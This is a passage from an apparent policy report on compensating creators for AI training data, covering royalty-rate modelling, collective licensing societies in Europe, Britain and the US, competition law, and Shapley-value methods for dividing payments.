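*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* makes a theoretical objection that goes further. In its model, two creators of different quality sell their work on a platform that also sells work generated by an AI trained on theirs. If the platform pays nothing for training, it has to keep prices at a level where the weaker creator still makes sales, or she will leave and take her data with her. Once it pays for training, it can raise the price of creators' work, let AI take all her customers,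 and still keep her, because her share of the AI revenue covers her costs. The payment makes the creators better off and consumers worse off, but it buys no additional data and doesn't improve the AI.

This result applies best to sites such as Shutterstock, which sell both human and AI pictures and set the price of each. Paying royalties to novelists would not let OpenAI raise the price of novels. The model also fixes each creator's output and lets her choose only whether to stay or leave, so it could not have shown payment leading her to produce more. It does show that a regulator should not treat the number of people who accept royalties as a sign that new work is increasing, because the weaker creator stays on the platform as a supplier of data without selling anything.

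Direct evidence would be more conclusive than either model. Peukert calls for studies of how output responded when streaming services such as Spotify changed their payment rules, or when governments changed grants for artists. Such studies would show how much extra work a given sum produces. Until somebody does them, the cost of the missing works remains the least reliable number in the calculation.

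### How much fresh data matters

The case for any royalty depends on AI losing value when the supply of new work falls, so the exponent *m* is crucial. Peukert chose 0.5 by judgement. At that value, if the flow of new work falls by a fifth, society loses about a fifth of AI's total value, because a drop in *A* reduces both the number of users and the gain to each. With the appendix's inputs, a royalty is still worthwhile until *m* falls to about 0.05, a tenth of the chosen figure. The new works cost little compared with the benefits of AI, so even a slight improvement in AI covers their cost, provided that the $2.2 billion is about right.

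Data seems to go stale much faster in some fields than in others. In one experiment, personalised news recommendations lost all their advantage after a day and a half without new data on the reader's clicks. But that data is a by-product of reading, so no royalty is needed to produce it. Language models age much more slowly. The study cites work suggesting that models trained on data up to 2019 were still useful for general tasks in 2025, and it puts the half-life of training data at three to five years. Its monthly decay rate of 1.5% corresponds to a half-life of a little under four years.

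Retrieval also reduces the need for fresh training data, since a chatbot can look up this morning's news without having trained on it. New work remains as important, because somebody still has to write the article, but the payment that keeps the reporter employed may need to come from a charge on retrieval. A royalty calculated from the staleness of training data would not account for this. Developers can also commission fresh material from experts, as they already do on a large scale.

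In one respect, the formula probably overstates the value of data. In the formula, the value of AI rises in direct proportion to the stock of works, so doubling the stock doubles the most that users would pay. But according to the study's review of the evidence, each additional batch of data improves performance by less than the previous one. A smaller stock would therefore reduce the value of AI by less than the formula implies, at least for material that resembles what developers already have. For subjects with little coverage, such as a regional language or a new programming tool, the formula may be more accurate.

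### Finding the rate

A regulator would need to know how data turns into value, how fast it goes stale and what new works cost, and Peukert acknowledges that good evidence is scarce on all three. The study presents its numbers as illustrations, not policy advice, which is wise because the $2.2 billion rests on some odd inputs. It takes the cost of a work from an estimate for songs in 2011, which comes to $1.64 each in 2025 prices, too little to record a song in a studio or send a reporter to court. The stock of 404 works does not come from a count. It matches the $404 that a user would pay at most, because the formula makes the two numbers equal when the data is complete and fresh. The model shows well how the royalty depends on each input, but a committee could not use the $2.2 billion as a budget.

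Measuring the harm directly would not be easy either. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that harm to creative workers is harder to trace than a data centre's use of energy or water, because it falls on many scattered people. The choice of measure also affects what companies do. A tax credit based on the total a company pays to creators would encourage a few large deals, while one based on the number of creators it pays would encourage many tiny payments.

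Given so much uncertainty, the choice of rate should take into account which mistake costs more. If the rate is slightly too high, users pay a bit more and a few of them leave, but if it is too low, too little new work is produced and AI loses value for everybody. Peukert shows that the loss from setting the rate too high grows with the square of the error, so a small excess costs very little, while the loss from setting it too low grows in proportion to the error. With the appendix's inputs, a rate ten percentage points too high costs society about $0.15 billion a year, and one ten points too low costs about $7 billion. Peukert concludes that a regulator should lean slightly towards a higher rate.

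The advice holds only for modest errors, as the $14 billion loss at a 97% royalty shows. It also depends on strong competition between developers, because the same royalty does more harm where a few firms dominate. The model treats technical progress as independent of the royalty. If the royalty slowed investment in better AI, setting it too high would cost more than estimated here. Peukert thinks the effect would have to be extreme to change the ranking of the policies. That seems plausible at a 3% royalty, but much less so at 49%.

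The revenue on which a royalty is charged matters as much as the percentage. One European proposal would have charged AI companies an interim flat fee of 5% to 7% of global revenue. Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* objects that the proposal does not specify whose revenue, or from which activity. For Anthropic, which sells little besides AI, the fee would be $3.4 billion to $4.8 billion a year. Google's fee could be several times as much if it included revenue from advertising and phones that does not depend on training data.

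Some economists would avoid setting a rate in advance. Gans (2026), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, finds that a rule applied after the fact, such as fair use, can produce higher expected welfare than traditional copyright rules. A court can assess harm that has already happened, while a regulator has to predict it. But courts are little help to small creators, since a photographer who has lost $500 cannot afford to sue.

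### The case against mandatory payment

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, makes a broad case against compulsory licensing in its *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe*. It first argues that such licensing is impractical because training sets contain hundreds of billions of words, and no existing method can trace each owner and pay in proportion to what each work added to the model.

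Sag (2025) argues in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* that a single work adds almost nothing to a model trained on trillions of words. Sag calculates that the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3. Sag expects a collective scheme to pay almost nobody except large copyright owners who already have deals, and to work more like a tax than like music licensing societies.

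A statutory royalty would work like a tax, but so do Europe's levies on private copying, which still pay creators. Peukert considers tracking individual works unrealistic and would divide the money using broader data. The tax objection is stronger against the claim that a royalty would reward people for their contribution to a model. If nobody can measure that contribution, the scheme has to reward something else, such as the number of works or their popularity.

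ITIF also warns that developers would train outside Europe and leave out European works, making models worse at European languages. That depends on what the royalty is charged on. A developer that pays only when it trains on European works can save money by leaving them out. But if the royalty is a percentage of its European sales, whatever it trained on, leaving them out saves nothing and makes the product worse for European customers. India's plan, which cuts the royalty as the share of proprietary data rises, would keep some of the incentive to avoid people's work.

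The think tank's third objection is that the money would go mainly to large media companies and management organisations, and individual creators would receive little of it. The evidence supports this, but large companies also receive most of the money from voluntary deals, so the objection is to how copyright income is divided in general. It would be much weaker if the law reserved part of the royalty for the people who made the works.

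ITIF adds that compulsory licensing would crowd out the voluntary deals now emerging. The American licence for songs gives this some support, since its official rate became a ceiling. The think tank admits that the deals also count against its position, because they show that developers get something valuable under the exception without paying for it. However, ProMarket's *Content licensing agreements will concentrate markets without standardized access* (2025) argues that private deals give power to whoever controls large archives. Only rich developers can afford many such deals, while a statutory licence would give a start-up the same access as Google.

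Its final objection is that a training licence would not cover retrieval, which is another way AI uses people's work. This is right, and it matters more each year as publishers' deals shift towards live access. A law could require payment for both, but it would need separate rules for each, because a retrieved article has an identifiable owner and a known number of uses.

European politicians have so far preferred voluntary arrangements. On 10 March 2026, three months after Peukert's study appeared, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, it urges the Commission to make voluntary collective licensing easier, require full transparency from developers, and presume infringement where a developer fails to provide it. Societies and developers would then negotiate the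 price themselves, and a society would need enough members to make negotiating worth a developer's time. Wolters Kluwer's *European Parliament Study Recommends Statutory Licensing as the Optimal Copyright Framework* points out that Peukert's study largely leaves aside whether existing EU copyright law would allow statutory licensing, its preferred policy.

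## Collective management societies: pooling rights and dividing the money

The voluntary licences that the European Parliament favours depend on collective management societies. French composers founded SACEM, one of the oldest music societies, in 1851, because no composer could visit every café that played their songs and ask for money. Societies now license music on the radio, photocopying in schools and many other uses where each payment is too small to be worth negotiating. Gervais and Finlay (2026) make the economic case in *Collective Management*, a paper for the Copyright Clearance Center, an American society. When arranging a licence costs more than the licence is worth, people either give up the use or go ahead without permission. A society reduces this problem by spreading the cost over thousands of owners.

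### How a payment passes through a society

A new Swedish licence is a simple example, though it is unrelated to AI. STIM, the songwriters' society, and IFPI Sweden, which represents record companies, began to license music for podcasts on 2 December 2026.

A society first needs a *mandate*, the owners' permission to license their works. STIM could already license songs for podcasts, but each record company had to agree to add its recordings. Universal and many independent labels agreed, which gave the podcast licence about 5 million recordings. Sony and Warner are not part of it, according to *Stim and IFPI Sweden launch podcast music licence* (Boles, 2026).

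The society then publishes a price, called a *tariff*. The News International's *Sweden launches one-stop music license for podcasts* (2026) gives a tariff of 4.6 öre per streamed minute of music, which falls as the number of streams rises. At that rate, if an episode contains two minutes of music and 10,000 people stream it, the podcast company owes 920 kronor, or about $92.

Next the society has to find out which works the customer used and match each title to the owners in its database. It deducts its costs and pays out the rest. After a 15% deduction, the owners of the song and the recording would share 782 kronor.

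AI training disrupts almost every step of collective management. The Council of the European Union's *Policy questionnaire on the Challenges facing Collective Management Organizations* (2025), which summarises replies from 24 governments, found that societies rarely license works for training. Most of them blame developers, who rely on the text-and-data-mining exception, say European law does not apply to them, or refuse to disclose their datasets because these are trade secrets. A society that doesn't know which works were used cannot match them to their owners.

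Some societies also lack a mandate to license everything that developers copy. Those that represent songwriters do not control the recordings, and many film producers and record companies prefer to license their own catalogues.

Britain has not yet solved the reporting problem either. Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* called for a legal duty to disclose training works, and the government replied in August 2026 that it was reviewing best practice.

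### Overheads and unclaimed money

Several EU countries cap a society's operating costs at 15% to 20% of the money it collects, and some societies report costs below 10%. Small and new societies usually spend a larger share, because a database and a payment system cost a lot even if little money passes through them. The 10% for administration in Peukert's model therefore suits a large, established society, and a new one for bloggers or illustrators would probably need more.

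Money often passes through several organisations before it reaches the rights owner. In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) collects fees for copying text and passes them to two member organisations, PLS for publishers and ALCS for authors. If two organisations in a chain each kept 10% of what they received, the owner would get 81% of the fee, or about 73% if a foreign society also took 10%.

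EU law generally gives societies nine months after the end of the financial year to pay rights owners. If a society cannot find an owner after three years, its members can usually decide what to do with the money, within limits set by national law. The members who vote are people the society has found, so they may benefit when it fails to find others.

Supervisors in some EU countries say one of the most common breaches of the rules is poor distribution of money, including too little effort to find rights owners. They can impose fines ranging from €800 to €880,000, but many countries have never punished a society. Supervisors say a warning is usually enough.

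### Voluntary, extended and mandatory management

Under *voluntary* collective management, a society licenses only the works of owners who have given it permission. A society can offer an extended collective licence, which also covers non-members' works, only once it represents a substantial number of owners in the field. Those non-members can claim a share of the money. Under *mandatory* collective management, owners can exercise a particular right only through a society. EU countries use this system for cable retransmission of television. As Wolters Kluwer points out, the system differs from a statutory licence because the society can still refuse to license.

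Suppose a country has 50,000 illustrators, 20,000 of whom belong to a society. A voluntary licence covers at most those 20,000. An extended licence also covers non-members unless they withdraw, so if 1,000 of them do, it covers 49,000 illustrators. The society must then find 29,000 people it has never dealt with. If each is owed £40, it would hold £1.16 million for them, and many would not know that the money existed.

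Denmark approved its first extended licence for AI on 8 December 2025. It lets the society Tekst & Node license literary works for internal use in AI tools at schools, institutions and companies. It does not cover training a model for sale.

Danish copyright owners face two separate choices (Foged 2026, *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*). If they do nothing, anyone with lawful access may mine their works free under the European exception. If they reserve their rights, the extended licence applies and they are entitled to a share of the fees. If they also withdraw from the extended licence, nobody may mine their works without permission. These steps are harder for writers who work alone than for publishers and composers, whose organisations have advised them to reserve their rights.

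### AI licences on offer in late 2026

Societies have made much more progress with licences for office use than with licences for training. An office licence lets an employee paste a journal article into a chatbot and ask for a summary. A training licence lets a developer use the article to build the chatbot.

| Society | Training licence | Office use of AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| CLA, Britain | In preparation; publishers could opt in from March 2026 | Included since May 2025 |
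| Tekst & Node, Denmark | None | Extended licence approved in December 2025 |
| STIM, Sweden | Music, since September 2025 | None |
| GEMA, Germany | Proposed in 2024 for music generators | None |
| Copyright Clearance Center, United States | Offers one for AI systems | Included in its annual licence |
| Copyright Agency, Australia | Consulting its members in May 2026 | News since May 2025; other works planned for mid-2026 |

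Office licences are easier to sell because the customers already exist. A law firm that pays for photocopying gets the AI permission in the same contract, and it cannot plausibly claim not to know what its staff paste into AI tools. The British licence restricts what customers may do with the resulting text, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use* (2025). CLA and its Australian counterpart have agreed that each may include the other's works in its licences, which CLA (2026) calls the first AI agreement between two such societies.

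Money from office licences goes to owners of material that professionals read at work, such as trade magazines and medical journals. A poet receives little of it, even if a developer trained on all of their poems.

CLA has repeatedly delayed its training licence, promising it first for the third quarter of 2025 and later for 2026. Its general counsel told the UK Parliament that large publishers and news companies were getting most of the direct deals, and that the licence would serve copyright owners who could not get such deals. The licence would cover only text, for both training and retrieval.

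Tobitt's *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (2026) reported in March that PLS had begun asking publishers to opt in to the scheme and that CLA was in early talks with AI companies. The works would go into an online store that developers pay to use. Later that month, the law firm Proskauer noted in its *Q&A* (2026) that no British collective licence for training was operating yet, and doubted that one would be broad enough or affordable for developers. In the autumn, PLS's *IPG Autumn Conference 2026* still described collective licensing as a "possible route", so a working market had probably not emerged by then.

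PLS has a sound base for an AI training licence. It represents more than 4,500 publishers and handled over £48 million in 2024/25, an average of nearly £11,000 per publisher. ALCS represents more than 125,000 writers and has paid them over £700 million since 1977. Societies of this size can find their members and pay them for AI training if somebody buys the licence.

STIM has gone further and licensed its first AI customer, Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that helps people make songs. The licence combines fees with a share of revenue. Songwriters have to opt in, and another company's software estimates which songs influenced an output. This tests every step from mandate to payout, but a start-up's fees divided among thousands of songwriters are unlikely to change what anyone writes. Canada's SOCAN is working with a technology company on similar software, according to Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical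 AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026).

Government policy may weaken the position of Copyright Agency, the Australian society. IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) described a leaked plan for a copyright exception with an opt-out. If it became law, developers could train for free on any work whose owner had not opted out, and Copyright Agency could sell licences only for the rest.

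### The price of a training licence

There is no accepted way to price a training licence. The societies that replied to the Council's questionnaire suggested flat fees, prices based on the size of the catalogue, and a share of the developer's revenue. One proposed calculating what a customer would have paid for human work. It knows of two regional television companies that broadcast their own AI-generated sound instead of commercial music, and it can charge them its ordinary music tariff. This method works when AI replaces something customers already license, but it can't be used to price a chatbot's answer about tax.

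GEMA suggested 30% of a music generator's net income for the songs alone, with further payments when people use the generated music. On streaming services, songwriters and publishers usually receive between 10% and 15% of revenue, and the owners of recordings receive about four times as much. If AI companies paid 30% for songs and kept the same proportions, they would owe 150% of their net income in total. GEMA could get its 30% only if record companies accepted a much smaller share, relative to songwriters and publishers, than they receive from streaming.

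The Nordic Collective Management Organisations' *Position on licensing of generative AI* (2025) asks for licences at three stages: when developers train a model, when they offer it to the public, and when people use what it produces. If a court found that one stage needed no licence, owners could still charge for the others. Charging at each stage also increases the risk that several organisations will charge for the same song.

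Court rulings largely determine how much developers risk by refusing these terms. *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026) summarises two European cases. In GEMA's case against OpenAI, a German court found that ChatGPT infringed copyright by storing song lyrics in the model and reproducing them. The outcome of *Like Company v. Google* was that the mining exception permits training but outputs may infringe. European societies therefore have a stronger claim to payment for outputs than for training, unless owners have reserved their rights.

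In the United States, the appeals court's ruling against Ross increases the pressure on developers to buy licences. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects 'fair use' defense over AI training* (2026) reported that record companies and music publishers supported Thomson Reuters in the case. But Ross competed directly with Thomson Reuters, so a developer of general chatbots may still prefer to train without a licence and risk a lawsuit.

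A society can also charge too much by selling permission that its customers do not need. Viveca Still (2026), in *Licensing works for AI*, questions whether Nordic societies comply with EU rules when their licences include uses that copyright exceptions already allow. Gervais and Finlay would answer that it is often unclear what the exceptions cover, and that a licence removes the doubt. A cautious company may value that certainty, but it justifies only a price that reflects the legal risk, not the full price of a use that certainly needs permission.

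### Dividing money among unknown works

A society can count each time a developer retrieves an article to answer a question, but it has no similar count when a developer trains on a billion documents. It may collect a single fee for training and still have to choose how to divide it. Some music licences use software that estimates each song's influence, but most societies would have to rely on a simpler method.

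Suppose a society has £900,000 to distribute after costs and three members. An archive publisher owns 90,000 articles, a local news site owns 9,990, and a novelist has written ten bestselling books. Annual sales are £800,000 for the novelist and £100,000 for each of the others. The society could divide the money by the number of works in each catalogue, by past sales, equally among members, or by each member's share of a sample of the training data. In that sample, 39% of the passages come from the archive, 60% from the news site and 1% from the novels.

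| Payout rule | Archive publisher | Local news site | Novelist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of works | £810,000 | £89,910 | £90 |
| Past sales | £90,000 | £90,000 | £720,000 |
| Equal shares | £300,000 | £300,000 | £300,000 |
| Sample of training data | £351,000 | £540,000 | £9,000 |

The novelist would receive 8,000 times as much under one rule as under another, even though the developer did the same thing. Members will therefore fight over the rule, and the largest members often have the most votes or the best lawyers.

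Dividing the money by past sales is attractive because societies and publishers already have the figures. But sales measure what readers want, which may have little to do with what a model learned. This rule would also carry over the inequality of existing payouts. In 1994 Britain's Performing Right Society shared about £20 million among 15,500 writers for performances and broadcasts. The top 9% received 81% of it, and just over half received less than £100 each. These figures are old, but a rule based on popularity would probably still produce unequal payments.

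Paying per work spreads the money more widely but rewards people for splitting one work into several. A publisher that registered each chapter separately would get twenty shares for a twenty-chapter book. Paying per word avoids this but favours longer works, so a telephone directory would earn more than a poem.

Collective management societies have traditionally used sampling to divide photocopying fees. A society asks some customers to record what they copy for a few weeks and then scales up the result. If customers make 3 million copies a year and the sample catches 2,000 of them, each recorded copy stands for 1,500. Large publishers receive roughly the right share. A book that people rarely copy will usually be missing from the sample and earn nothing, but if one copy is recorded, the book will earn the fees for 1,500.

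A society could sample training data if an independent auditor drew passages from the developer's dataset and told the society only who owned them, so the developer would not have to publish a full list of the works it used. In a sample of 10,000 passages, a catalogue that makes up 1% of the data would appear about 100 times, usually between 80 and 120. That is accurate enough for a publisher. But a novelist whose work makes up one millionth of the data would have a 1% chance of appearing at all, so small owners would need a fixed payment or shares averaged over many similar works.

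VG Wort, the German writers' society, already pays authors fixed amounts for web texts from its copying levies. Authors place an invisible counter in a page, and the text usually qualifies if it has at least 1,800 characters and about 1,500 visits in a year. The payment is typically a few tens of euros. A visit count doesn't measure a text's value for training, but the threshold excludes millions of little-read pages, and one organisation can run the scheme cheaply.

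Societies that pay for registered works also have to decide how to treat works made by machines. Most European societies have no tool to detect them and rely on their members' honesty. All those that answered the Council's question agreed that fully AI-generated works should earn nothing, but they differ over works that people make with AI's help. One society pays 10% of the normal amount for works that are mostly AI-assisted. Another registers the AI's part as if it belonged to someone outside the society and pays nothing for it. Others pay the full amount because choosing and editing involve creative work. One society investigates members who register an unnaturally large number of songs, which is sensible if each song brings a payment.

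### The European Parliament's resolution

The European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the text its legal affairs committee sent to the vote, asks the European Commission to help societies set up a voluntary licence for each sector, open to individual creators and small companies. Owners could still refuse or negotiate alone. The EU's intellectual property office, EUIPO, would support the process and could manage a single list of works whose owners have excluded them from training. Parliament's resolution of March 2026 is not binding, but it shows the Commission what kind of law Parliament would probably support.

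The text goes further on news, suggesting a presumption that, for uses such as retrieval, a society represents press publishers and journalists unless they choose to license individually. This would work much like an extended licence. The text also opposes letting developers buy a global training licence for a flat payment, and says the price should depend on relevant factors and good-faith negotiation. Peukert's preferred policy, a statutory rate for all works, would probably struggle to win this Parliament's support.

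The most valuable proposal for societies may be the presumption that a developer has used a work if it fails to meet its transparency duties. The developer would have to prove otherwise, and if it lost, it would also pay the owners' reasonable legal costs. At present, a society has to show that a particular song was in a dataset it has never seen. The presumption would make it risky to keep the dataset secret, and buying a licence might be cheaper.

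### Whether a collective licence can cover a training set

Wolters Kluwer's two-part article *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training: Feasible or Flawed?* finds serious weaknesses in every version of collective licensing. A voluntary licence covers only owners who know about the scheme and choose to join. Because small creators often lack the time or knowledge to join, the catalogue stays incomplete and developers cannot rely on it to protect them from lawsuits. Large developers can also bypass the society and deal directly with the biggest owners.

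Tom West, the chief executive of PLS, told Tobitt he expects buyers anyway because websites are blocking crawlers, lawsuits are multiplying, and developers need human work as machine-made pages fill the web. West thinks a society will be most useful for specialist material scattered among many small publishers. His argument is persuasive for a developer that wants a collection of gardening magazines or engineering manuals, but much less so for one that wants the whole web, since a licence from 4,500 publishers does not protect it from claims by the owners of a million blogs.

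Press publishers have already tried to sell collective licences to technology companies. A 2019 EU law gave them a right to payment when online services use their articles. According to the Council of the European Union's *Policy questionnaire regarding lessons learned on Article 15 of the CDSM Directive* (2025), two governments that allowed collective licences for this right found that the services were not interested. In another country, the culture ministry rejected a society's proposed tariffs, several publishers left, and the society gave up its extended licence. One online company signed agreements covering more than 5,000 publications in 24 countries, and most governments that knew of agreements under this right said they were individual. Even a society with a legal right to sell licences may therefore find no buyer when technology companies can deal with publishers one at a time.

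Extended licences solve the problem of coverage but create others. Wolters Kluwer points out that a national extended licence applies in only one country, so a developer might need 27 to cover the EU. The licence also cannot override the European mining exception, so fees can be charged only for works whose owners have reserved their rights. If it covers only training, the developer remains liable when the model reproduces a text. Extending it to outputs would take more control away from owners who never joined the collective management society.

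Spain's abandoned draft decree would also have required developers to stop using a work within ten working days of the owner's withdrawal. A developer can delete a file in that time, but removing what a finished model learned from it is very difficult without retraining it. A workable rule would apply withdrawals only to future models and require payment for as long as the existing one is on sale.

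Paying twice is easier to avoid. If a developer already has a direct licence for a tenth of a society's catalogue, the society can reduce the fee accordingly. American broadcasters can already pay music societies less when they license some songs directly.

Extended licences suit a national project better than a global chatbot. In Sweden, smaller organisations considered one for a Swedish language model, according to *ECL as a solution for training of AI* (2024). For such a project, most of the relevant writers live in one country, a few societies represent them, and the developer trains under that country's law. A large American developer has none of these advantages and could train elsewhere.

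Wolters Kluwer prefers a technical solution: owners would publish standard licence terms that software can read, and developers would buy permission automatically. The model is online advertising, where exchanges handle billions of tiny transactions a day. This would lower the cost of each sale, and Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl already does something similar. But the proposed system would not help an illustrator whose pictures appear on other people's sites, and each owner would still bargain alone.

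### Joint bargaining under American competition law

American competition law makes it hard for creators to bargain together, because it forbids competitors to agree on prices and self-employed authors count as competitors. The law protects employees who form unions and strike, but generally not freelancers. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC, who had refused to take court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. Novelists who jointly withheld their books from OpenAI until it paid more would face much the same problem.

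In 1979 the US Supreme Court held, in *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS*, that a single licence for all of a music society's songs was not automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because a licence for millions of songs is a different product, which no songwriter could sell alone. There is a good argument for treating a licence to train on a million books the same way, but courts would look closely at whether members remained free to make their own deals. The two largest American music societies, ASCAP and BMI, have operated since 1941 under court orders that require them to allow members this freedom. They must also license anyone who applies, and a federal judge can set the fee if the two sides disagree.

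An American society can therefore cut the cost of licensing without gaining much power to raise the price. Its more valuable members can leave for better deals, and it cannot organise a refusal to sell. This matters most when creators face only a few developers, because buyers with monopsony power can hold the price down even when licences cost nothing to arrange.

Congress has granted antitrust exemptions before, such as the one that lets record companies and performers negotiate internet radio royalties collectively. Two bills introduced in 2023 would have let news publishers bargain jointly with large platforms, and small-scale musicians with streaming services and AI developers, but neither passed. The US Copyright Office has encouraged the Justice Department to give guidance on joint bargaining. For now, a class action is one of the few lawful ways for American authors to negotiate a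 price together. The Anthropic settlement set a price for nearly half a million books, but only after the company had copied them.

### Forum writers and open-source programmers

Collective management works best for people who own valuable rights and have already registered their works. Forum writers usually meet neither condition. They post under pseudonyms, so no society has their names or bank details, and collecting that information would cost more than most of the writers could earn.

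Programmers who publish open-source code have already given everyone permission to copy it, usually on conditions such as keeping the author's name with it. Stack Overflow's answers carry a Creative Commons licence with similar conditions. A collective management society would have little to sell to an AI developer that met those conditions, though it is unclear how a model could credit everyone whose code it learned from. Programmers sued GitHub and OpenAI in 2022 over missing credit, which suggests that some of them care more about recognition than about fees.

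Switching to a stricter licence would probably not help. Hollich advises people who share their work to choose the most permissive Creative Commons licence that meets their goals, because restrictive terms hinder human users and do little to stop AI developers.

A payment could instead go to the institutions that these contributors depend on, such as the foundations that maintain widely used software or the hosts of public forums. Europe's private copying levies already support cultural funds in a similar way. Individual programmers would receive nothing directly, but the money could pay for servers, security fixes and moderators. A few hundred organisations are also much easier to find than millions of pseudonymous contributors. Copyright societies are poorly suited to running such a fund, because their members would be voting to give money to people outside the society. A government could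 more easily require the fund as a condition of a levy.

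## The Shapley value as a rule for dividing royalties

A collective management society can divide a training fee by counting works, tracking sales or sampling the dataset, but none of these methods measures how much a contributor's work improved the model. The Shapley value is the best-known attempt to define that amount. Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, sketched it in 1951 as a way to divide what a group produces together. He won a Nobel prize in 2012, partly for this work.

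The US Copyright Royalty Judges, who set the rates that streaming services pay for songs, already use the Shapley value. In 2015 they had to split the last $1 million of a cable television fund between two claimants, and they called the Shapley value "the optimal measure" for such a task (Lichtman 2024, *Shapley Analysis*). They relied on it again in decisions about streaming rates in 2019 and 2023.

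### Averaging over every order

Suppose a developer trains a model on three archives. A and B contain the same material, which adds 60 to the model's value, and C contains different material, which adds 40. The model is worth 100 with all three archives, with only A and C, or with only B and C.

The developer could add the archives one at a time and credit each with the value it adds at that point. A would then earn 60 if it were added before B and nothing if it were added after. No order is more correct than another, so Shapley's method averages each archive's credit over all six orders.

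| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 40 |

In symbols, *v*(S) is the value of a model trained on the data of a group S, and *n* is the number of contributors. The Shapley value of contributor *i* is:

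φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not include *i*. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds to S. Archive A adds 60 to an empty model, which happens in a third of the orders, and 60 to a model that has only C, which happens in a sixth. It adds nothing if B has already arrived. Its value is therefore 60 ÷ 3 + 60 ÷ 6 = 30.

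A simpler rule, called *leave-one-out*, pays each archive the value the model would lose without it. Removing A or B alone does not reduce the model's value, because the other has the same material. The rule therefore pays A 0, B 0 and C 40, and leaves 60 unassigned, although the model would be worth only 40 if both A and B refused to take part. Web data contains many duplicates, so a leave-one-out royalty would often pay no one for material the model depends on.

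### Four properties

The Shapley value is the only payout rule with all of the following properties. Each has a practical meaning for a royalty.

*Efficiency* means that the payments add up to the whole value, as 30, 30 and 40 do here, leaving no remainder to allocate. The term does not refer to administrative costs.

*Symmetry* means that two owners receive the same royalty if their data adds the same value to every possible group of other owners' data. A famous newspaper and an obscure one with equally useful articles would earn the same. The time and money spent on the work do not count, so a month of reporting earns no more than a page written in ten minutes that helped the model just as much.

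Under the *dummy* property, an owner whose data adds the same amount no matter who else takes part receives that amount. This is why C gets 40. An owner whose data never adds anything gets nothing, so registering a work would not be enough to earn a payment.

*Linearity* means that values add up across uses. If an archive is worth 5 to a chatbot and 3 to a translation tool, it is worth 8 to the two together. A society could calculate the archive's value for each product separately and send one payment.

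These properties make the rule easy to defend to people who distrust one another, but they don't determine whether anyone will take part at the resulting price. In *Compensation Design*, Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026) studied a platform that divides a fixed budget among contributors who each have private costs and can stay out. They found a case in which Shapley payments never lead to a stable outcome, because for every possible set of participants, someone inside would rather leave or someone outside would rather join.

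They also studied a rule, related to leave-one-out, that pays each participant the budget multiplied by the fraction of the value that would be lost without them. If nobody's cost exceeds the budget and extra contributors add less and less value, this rule always has a stable outcome. When each cost is small compared with the budget, every stable outcome produces at least about half the value of the best outcome the budget could buy.

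With a budget of $100 and costs of $10 per archive, the rule first pays A and B nothing, so one of them leaves. The other then receives $60, C receives $40, and the model loses no value. Shapley payments would keep both A and B, at $30 each, and the second copy would cost $10 to supply without improving the model. Paying both is arguably fairer if the archives already exist, but the rule that drives one out wastes less effort when the work has yet to be made. The instability under Shapley payments may matter little in practice, since Anagnostides and colleagues also show that the same guarantee of roughly half holds on average if contributors adjust their choices through experience.

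### The Shapley Royalty Share

To apply Shapley's formula to a generative model, somebody has to put a number on the value of a model that nobody has sold. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, start from one output that a user has paid for, such as a picture. A generative model assigns a probability to each output it could produce. They ask how likely the same picture would have been if the developer had trained on only some of the owners' data:

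v(S) = log [ p_S(x) ÷ p_0(x) ]

Here *x* is the picture and p_S(x) is its probability under a model trained on the data of the owners in S, given the user's prompt. The baseline p_0(x) is its probability under a model trained only on public-domain (copyright-free) material. If the baseline model had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a sentence and one owner's data raises that to one in a thousand, the data is worth about 10 bits, where each bit is a doubling of the probability.

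The *Shapley Royalty Share* of each owner is their Shapley value divided by the total for all owners, with negative values counted as zero. Suppose three owners have values of 10, 5 and −3 for a picture that sold for $1, and the developer has agreed to pass on 30 cents. The first owner gets 20 cents, the second 10 cents and the third nothing.

Shares calculated by dividing by the total no longer have all of Shapley's properties. Wang and colleagues concede that efficiency loses its meaning for ratios, and suggest looking at *semivalues*, a broader family of rules that do not require it. Linearity also fails. Suppose that owners A and B have values of 9 and 1 for one output, and 0 and 2 for another, and that each output brings in a dollar of royalties. If the society divides each dollar separately, A gets $0.90 and B gets $1.10. If it adds up the values first and then divides the $2, A gets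 $1.50 and B gets $0.50. Dividing each payment separately seems more natural, since each customer paid for one output, but Shapley's theorem does not determine which method to use.

### Painters, logos and text collections

Wang and colleagues tested the formula with a few simulated owners at a time. For paintings, they used WikiArt, which holds about 80,000 artworks, and treated Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt as the owners. They trained an image generator on the other artists' paintings, then adapted it with different combinations of the four painters' works. The formula gave the highest share to the painter whose style the test picture matched, whether the picture was an original or generated. When they asked the model to blend Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, the formula credited the painters whose styles the model had combined.

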